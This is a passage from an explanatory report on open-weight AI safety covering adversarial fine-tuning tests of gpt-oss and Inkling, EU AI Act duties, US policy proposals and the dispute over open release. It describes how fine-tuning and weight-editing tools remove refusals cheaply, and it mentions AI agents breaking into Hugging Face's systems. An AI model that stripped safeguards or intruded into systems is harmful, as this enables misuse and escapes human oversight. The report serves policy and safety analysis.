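| OpenAI o3, a proprietary model | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests and worse on the other three; about equal on four outside tests | Equal or worse on every test |
| DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, all open-weight | Usually the best, but clearly ahead on only one of OpenAI's four tests | Not compared |
| Human experts | Better at long written answers, worse at finding faults in laboratory procedures | Not measured |

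OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means that a model could give beginners meaningful help in creating a known threat. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to what open models could already do in biology, without advancing the frontier. This finding contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, so much of the attack's gain was access to knowledge the model already had or could look up. Neither change helped with hacking, because the original model never refused those tests and rarely found anything useful online. It failed for more general reasons, such as managing its time badly and giving up too soon. In the most realistic hacking exercises, every model scored zero without hints.

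The comparison was stricter on gpt-oss than on rival open models, because OpenAI fine-tuned only gpt-oss. With the same fine-tuning, the rivals would presumably have scored higher, and gpt-oss's lead would have been smaller. But OpenAI was testing a model it wanted to release, and it relied mainly on its own tests, though it also worked with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks.

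### Why the answer ages

A worst-case test measures the best result that the testers could get with the methods they had. If $\theta$ stands for the published weights, $M_t$ for all the methods and tools available at time $t$, and $c(\theta, m)$ for the dangerous capability that method $m$ gets out of the weights, then the worst case is

$$W_t = \max_{m \in M_t} c(\theta, m)$$

The weights never change, but people keep inventing new methods and rarely forget old ones, so $W_t$ can rise but not fall. The developer's result is a lower bound even on the day of the test, because nobody can try every method.

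Wallace and colleagues name several ways they may have fallen short. Their training data was limited and their tools were simple. They also didn't try further large-scale training on the biology documents that had been filtered out. All of this could improve after release. For example, they used o3 to produce some of the training data, and an attacker a year later could use a stronger model.

The set of models that gpt-oss is compared with changes too. In *can open weight models ever be safe*, the think tank CFG objects that OpenAI measured gpt-oss against a "moving target" and did so without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability without comparable tests. Each stronger open model reduces what gpt-oss adds to the total risk, even if gpt-oss itself becomes more dangerous as methods improve.

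Comparing a model with the best open model so far helps to justify any single release, but small increases in risk can add up to a dangerous one over a series of releases. Suppose every developer may publish a model that scores up to two points higher on a test of dangerous capability than the best open model so far. After ten releases, the best open model could score twenty points higher, although no single release added more than two. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend judging the absolute risk as well. A developer would then need a fixed risk limit that applies whatever others have published.

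### Who else has run such a test

Casper and colleagues looked at the ten most downloaded families of open language models released between January and October 2025, one from each developer. Six developers had written at least a sentence or two about choosing safe training data. Only OpenAI reported testing its model with adversarial fine-tuning before release. The others may have run such tests without publishing them.

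At least one developer has since run a similar test. Thinking Machines, an AI company led by Mira Murati, released Inkling in July 2026. The model has around a trillion weights, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*, so few people could run it at home. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company fine-tuned Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on weapons and hacking tasks. The altered models remained comparable to existing open models on these tasks. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release.

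This appears to have been a milder test than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines trained its models to comply but doesn't describe training them to be as good as possible at biology or hacking, and it gives no scores for the altered versions. It reached its decision in much the same way, though, releasing Inkling partly because people could already download models at least as strong. Thinking Machines accepts that this isn't enough by itself, and says it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use.

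### Releasing in stages

A developer can delay publishing a model's weights, which is irreversible, and gather evidence first. Under the scheme Thinking Machines proposes, a small group gets access through an API, followed by the public, with monitoring. Selected users can fine-tune the model on the company's servers, and approved researchers can examine its internals. The company publishes the weights only if the evidence from these stages supports doing so. Until then, it can block users or withdraw the model.

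Each stage can reveal different problems. Ordinary users find faults that testers overlook, like the flattery in GPT-4o that became obvious within days. People who defend computer systems can use early access to fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. Hosted fine-tuning lets the developer see which changes people want to make and how those changes affect refusals. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer using it this way will typically not want to restrict the training data, since the aim is to see realistic misuse before the weights are public.

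None of the technical reports that Casper and colleagues examined mentioned staged release. Inkling-Small is a later, modest example of it. Axios reported in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) that Thinking Machines previewed the model on 15 July 2026 and held back the weights until after testing. The *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) dates the release to 30 July. A delay of about two weeks gives defenders little time, but Thinking Machines argues that slow stages also have a drawback, because lessons about a model go out of date as stronger models appear.

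A hosted preview can't show what people will do to a model once they have the weights. Anyone planning serious harm has a good reason to wait for the weights, because on a server the developer can read their requests and close their account. A hosted service also allows only the kinds of training the developer has built, while someone with the weights can edit them directly, combine them with another model or use a technique that doesn't exist yet. A developer that sees no misuse during a preview has learned mainly about users who were willing to be watched. To learn what other users could do, it has to attack its own model, as OpenAI did, and leave a safety margin for attackers who will have better methods.

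## What the rules ask of developers, hosts and modifiers

A regulator can order a company to withdraw a model, but if the weights are public, the order affects only the company's own copy. A rule's effect therefore depends on whether the party it binds still controls the checkpoint. The European Union's AI Act puts its duties for models mainly on the provider, which is usually the developer.

### The EU's duties for developers

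The Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a model normally counts if it was trained with more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, and can generate language, or images or video from text. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Offering the model for download or through an API counts as placing it on the market, wherever the company is based.

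Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Most must also write technical documentation for the authorities, give information to firms that build on the model and, if they are outside the EU, appoint a representative there. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the last three duties if anyone may use, change and share the model for free, and if its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it are public.

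None of these duties concerns refusals or what happens to them after fine-tuning. The Act imposes safety duties only on providers of models with systemic risk, meaning models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. It presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, and the Commission can also designate models below that level. The open-source exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. Their providers must test them, including with adversarial methods, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

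The European Commission (2025) wrote in its guidelines on the scope of these duties that providers must assess and reduce systemic risk continuously throughout a model's lifecycle, which starts with the main training run and includes the time after release. A provider that hosts its model can meet this duty by changing the model whenever it finds a new risk. A developer that has published the weights can keep testing its own copy, report what it finds and release a better version. But it can't reduce the risk from copies that other people already have, so most of the work on an open-weight model has to happen before release.

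A provider can argue that its model lacks the capabilities that create systemic risk, but it can't avoid the extra duties by citing its safeguards. The Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep managing. A post-hoc lock or tamper-resistant training would therefore help a provider meet the duties but wouldn't remove them. This seems right especially for open-weight models, since the capabilities remain after other people undo the safeguards.

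However, the definition is relative, since the Commission expects the capabilities that count as "most advanced" to change as models improve. An open model released next year that is as capable as today's best might no longer match the most advanced models, although it could do the same harm. The fixed threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP would still cover it if its training used enough compute.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

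### The Code of Practice and open release

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how providers can manage systemic risk. Signing the Code is voluntary, and a provider may show in some other way that it meets its duties.

The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists safeguards including filtering, continuous monitoring, refusal training, phased access and secure deployment environments. Signatories must also submit a report on the model's safety before release and update it as the risks change. Most of the safeguards work only on a model that the provider runs itself, and phased access ends when the weights become public. Published weights retain the effects of refusal training and of leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Anyone can remove the refusal training, but the effect of leaving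 out the dangerous material is harder to reverse.

The Code's security measures apply until the provider releases the model publicly or retires it. There is no point in guarding weights against theft once anyone can download them, but this cutoff means that an open release ends one of the provider's most demanding duties.

The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, which have all released open-weight models, aren't on the list, but they still have to follow the Act for any model they place on the EU market.

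In its 2025 comparison of AI developers, the Future of Life Institute checked whether companies protect their safeguards from fine-tuning. Seven of the eight companies had released the weights of at least one model, and the institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards on any of those models.

| Company | Weights of its most advanced model | Other weights released | Tamper-resistant safeguards on released weights |
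|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Protected | None listed | Not applicable |
| OpenAI | Protected | gpt-oss | None |
| Google DeepMind | Protected | Gemma | None |
| xAI | Protected | Grok 1 | None |
| Alibaba | Protected | Qwen3 | None |
| Meta | Released | – | None |
| DeepSeek | Released | – | None |
| Z.ai | Released | – | None |

This part of the comparison describes what each company did, without grading it. A company whose entry is "none" may still have taken precautions. OpenAI, for example, had cut gpt-oss's biology data and fine-tuned the model to find the worst case, but the entry mentions neither. "None" also doesn't prove that a company neglected a method that works, because published methods tend to fail when other researchers test them or to make the model much less useful.

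### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who changes another company's model can also become its provider under the Act. The law firm Slaughter and May explains in *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* that the change must significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses the amount of computing as an indicator of this, so a modifier becomes a provider if the change takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

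A modifier often can't find out or estimate how much computing it took to train the original model. In that case, according to *EU AI Act unpacked 27* by the law firm Freshfields, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP for any other model.

Removing a model's refusals takes far less than that. A common estimate of the computing needed for training is

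$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens the model trains on. Suppose a model with 100 billion weights took $10^{25}$ FLOP to train. Someone fine-tunes it for one pass on 10,000 harmful examples of 500 tokens each, or 5 million tokens in total. The fine-tuning takes

$$6 \times 10^{11} \times (5 \times 10^{6}) = 3 \times 10^{18}\ \text{FLOP}$$

and the line is at about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$. The person could do this a million times and still be below the line. With only ten examples, about as many as it took to remove the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, the fine-tuning would be about a billion times too small to count. Tools that edit the weights directly don't train the model at all.

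Even adding dangerous knowledge to a model can take far less than a third of the computing used to train it. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on 550 billion tokens, and their longest attacks used 305 million. Since the model size was the same in both cases, those attacks took about 0.06% of the original computing. A modifier would have to do about 600 times as much training to reach a third.

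Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve this, because a harmless change can take more computing than a harmful one. A firm that teaches a model to write database queries might use 50,000 examples, five times as many as the attacker above. Any threshold low enough to cover the attacker would also cover the firm. The Commission set the threshold high so that most people who adapt models don't take on a provider's duties.

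In principle, a regulator could still act against someone who removes safeguards. The underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk, and a model that no longer refuses to help with weapons arguably meets that test. The Commission calls its guidelines non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, and its FAQ presents the computing threshold as the specific condition under which a modifier becomes a provider.

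Many modifiers would fall outside the rules whatever the threshold. A person who alters a model for private use doesn't place it on the market. Someone who shares the altered model for free places it on the market only if the sharing is part of a commercial activity, and a hobbyist could dispute that it is.

A modifier above the threshold has to document only the change and the new training data, unless the model has systemic risk. In that case, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the modifier takes on all the duties for systemic risk, including notifying the Commission.

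The threshold never applies to the original provider, as the law firm Orrick points out in *EU Commission* (2025). Any later training by the provider or on its behalf, whatever its size, is part of the same model's lifecycle. If OpenAI adds a lock to one of its own checkpoints, it remains responsible for the same model. Read literally, the rule could also cover a customer's fine-tuning through an API, since the provider performs the training, although the customer chooses the data.

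A host that runs an unmodified copy of someone else's model doesn't fit the Act's definition of a model provider, because it neither developed the model nor had it developed. The guidelines cover only the AI Act, so other EU laws may apply to hosts and websites. A host that builds a model into a product may have separate duties for that product.

| Party | Duties under the Act's rules for models | Control of the checkpoint |
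|---|---|---|
| Developer of a proprietary model with systemic risk | Reduce risks throughout the lifecycle, report incidents, secure the model | Yes |
| Developer of an open-weight model with systemic risk | The same | Only until release |
| Developer of another model under a free licence | Copyright policy and summary of training data | Only until release |
| Modifier who uses up to a third of the original computing | Normally none | Its own copy |
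| Modifier who uses more than a third | Document the change; all systemic-risk duties if the original model has systemic risk | Its own copy |
| Host of an unmodified model | Normally none | Its own copy |

Almost all the people who remove safeguards are in the fourth row. They control the altered copy but have no duties under the rules for models. Those duties fall on the developer, who no longer controls the copies.

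### Proposals in Washington

In late April 2026, members of the US House attended a demonstration of altered models by NCITE, the counterterrorism research consortium, WXXI News reported. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said afterwards that he was frightened by how easily people could get such software on what he described as a sort of black market. Hugging Face openly lists thousands of altered models, so they are easier to find than that description suggests.

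In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, lawmakers proposed requiring a "kill switch" for AI models, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026). A developer can't switch off a downloaded copy, and a switch built into the model's software would be as easy to disable as a filter. A law requiring the switch to work on every copy would in effect prohibit open release.

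The Trump administration was also considering sanctions on Chinese developers of open models over the alleged theft of American technology. Sanctions might discourage future releases, but they wouldn't remove the weights people already have. Another reported idea was to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected in a statement published by the company that a ban would do nothing about misuse, because people who want to cause harm are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

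Amodei wants the government to require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. He wrote that the administration had moved in this direction and that recent industry proposals would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. This requirement would bind the developer while the developer still has the only copy of the model, unlike a kill switch. But the tests, like any worst-case tests, can't cover modification methods that nobody has invented yet.

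### What platforms and hosts can do

A website that hosts models can remove an altered one without the developer's help. Citing the International AI Safety Report, WXXI News reports that platforms such as Hugging Face can limit access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes. This makes the models harder to get, as Casper and colleagues note, but it doesn't remove existing copies.

A platform first has to find the altered models. Searching by label finds only the models whose makers label them as altered, and makers could stop doing so if platforms started removing labelled models. Testing every upload would be more reliable, but a platform would have the same work as the provider of 10,000 customised checkpoints, without fine-tuning fees to pay for it.

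Taking down an altered model also has little effect if the original model and the tool for altering it remain available, because a user can make a new altered copy within minutes. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed one such tool, Heretic, is preparing in case platforms take altered models down. He told NPR that he wanted the tool to stay available to the public because unrestricted models that only the powerful could use would "lock in power structure forever".

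A platform that removed every altered model would also affect people who study them for good reasons. The International AI Safety Report warns that once weights are public, it can be difficult to tell legitimate uses from malicious ones. A model marketed for cyberattacks is an easy case, but one that never refuses could serve a terrorist or someone who studies terrorism, and the platform cannot tell which from the file alone.

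The second option is to trace a model's origins, which researchers call provenance. Suppose one company releases a model, a second person removes its refusals, a third merges it with another model, a fourth compresses it and a fifth runs it as a service. If the service then helps someone commit fraud, a record of these steps would show who introduced the harmful behaviour. Casper and colleagues point out that open models often go through many such stages in different countries, which makes it harder to decide who is responsible. Under the EU guidelines, the four later parties would not normally be providers, because each would use far less than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

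The Commission acknowledges that merging models, compressing them and distilling them (training one model on another's output) make it difficult to say where one model ends and another begins. A platform could ask uploaders to name the model they started from, but a dishonest uploader can lie or leave the answer blank. Comparing two models' weights could reveal a close relationship even without the uploader's help, because a little fine-tuning barely changes most of them. That would identify the original model but not the person who altered it. It also requires a copy of the altered file, which outsiders won't have if the model never leaves a private computer.

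Casper and colleagues treat provenance as an open technical problem. They value it mainly as a way for developers and researchers to learn how people use open models and what effects those models have. These findings could help a developer decide what to release next, even if they came too late for the model studied.

A host that runs models for others has the most power of the three because it sees the requests. It can test a model before offering it, filter traffic and close accounts. Anthropic automatically screens queries to its own models for signs of hacking or work on biological weapons, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Hosts of open models could do the same, though a customer they turn away can go elsewhere. Screening can also block people who have a good reason to ask, as Hugging Face discovered in July.

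### Hugging Face's investigation

After Hugging Face detected the break-in, it wanted AI models to help reconstruct what the attackers had done. The attackers were AI agents, and their log contained more than 17,000 events. In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reports that it first tried leading proprietary models. This required submitting many real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

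Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own servers. This let it finish an analysis in hours that would usually take days. The attackers' data, and the passwords and keys mentioned in it, never left Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face advises other organisations to prepare for an attack by choosing and checking a capable model they can run themselves.

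The case shows that a provider's control can hinder defenders as well as attackers. It is weaker evidence that defenders need models without refusals, because Hugging Face doesn't mention altering GLM-5.2. A provider could partly solve the problem by verifying security teams' identities in advance and relaxing its filters for them, but that wouldn't help a company that doesn't want to send stolen passwords to an outside service. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and it passed its feedback to the providers.

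### The dispute over open release

Eight days after Hugging Face published its account, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted an open letter urging American lawmakers not to restrict open models too early. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face. Microsoft's copy of the letter (2026) shows that about 270 companies and organisations had signed by August.

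The signatories argue that open weights allow start-ups, universities and public institutions to use advanced AI without training a model from scratch or paying the highest prices. Companies can keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. The signatories also argue that defenders need models as capable as attackers' models, and that public weights let more people find and fix faults. Closed models can also be stolen, misused or fail in ways that outsiders can't see, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

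They concede that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that altered versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They argue that governments should base protections on "real and demonstrated harms" instead of prohibiting open weights. This works better for hosted models than for open ones, because nobody can recall an open model after someone has demonstrated its harm.

Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend after it appeared. Days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI and Anthropic as both opposing open models.

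Some critics had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei replied that the company had never advocated one, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. But he disputes that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers.

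His main example is biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. In computer security, Hugging Face could respond to an attacker just as fast by using the same kind of model, but a vaccine can't be ready within hours, however good the defenders' model is. The signatories may therefore be right about hacking but wrong about biology, and one rule for all open models wouldn't account for the difference.

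Both sides have money at stake. Axios notes that closed developers could gain from closer scrutiny of open models. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors. Many signatories would gain from more open models. Nvidia sells the processors that run them, and others host them or build products on them. These interests are a reason to check each side's factual claims, but they don't determine whether the claims are true.

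The two positions are closer than they appear. The signatories support rigorous testing and attempts to break a model's safeguards. Amodei wants to judge a model's risk by such tests instead of assuming that open models are riskier. They disagree about whether testing should be compulsory and whether a bad result should stop a release.

Compulsory testing in the United States alone wouldn't bind the Chinese companies that publish many of the strongest open models. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, the successor to the model that Hugging Face had used in its defence. Anthropic argued in a late-September report that GLM-5.3 poses a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone can download and modify it, *Media Monitor* reported in October. Amodei accepts that testing would work only if it were global and the Chinese government took part. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may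 be possible, since preventing them is in China's interest too.
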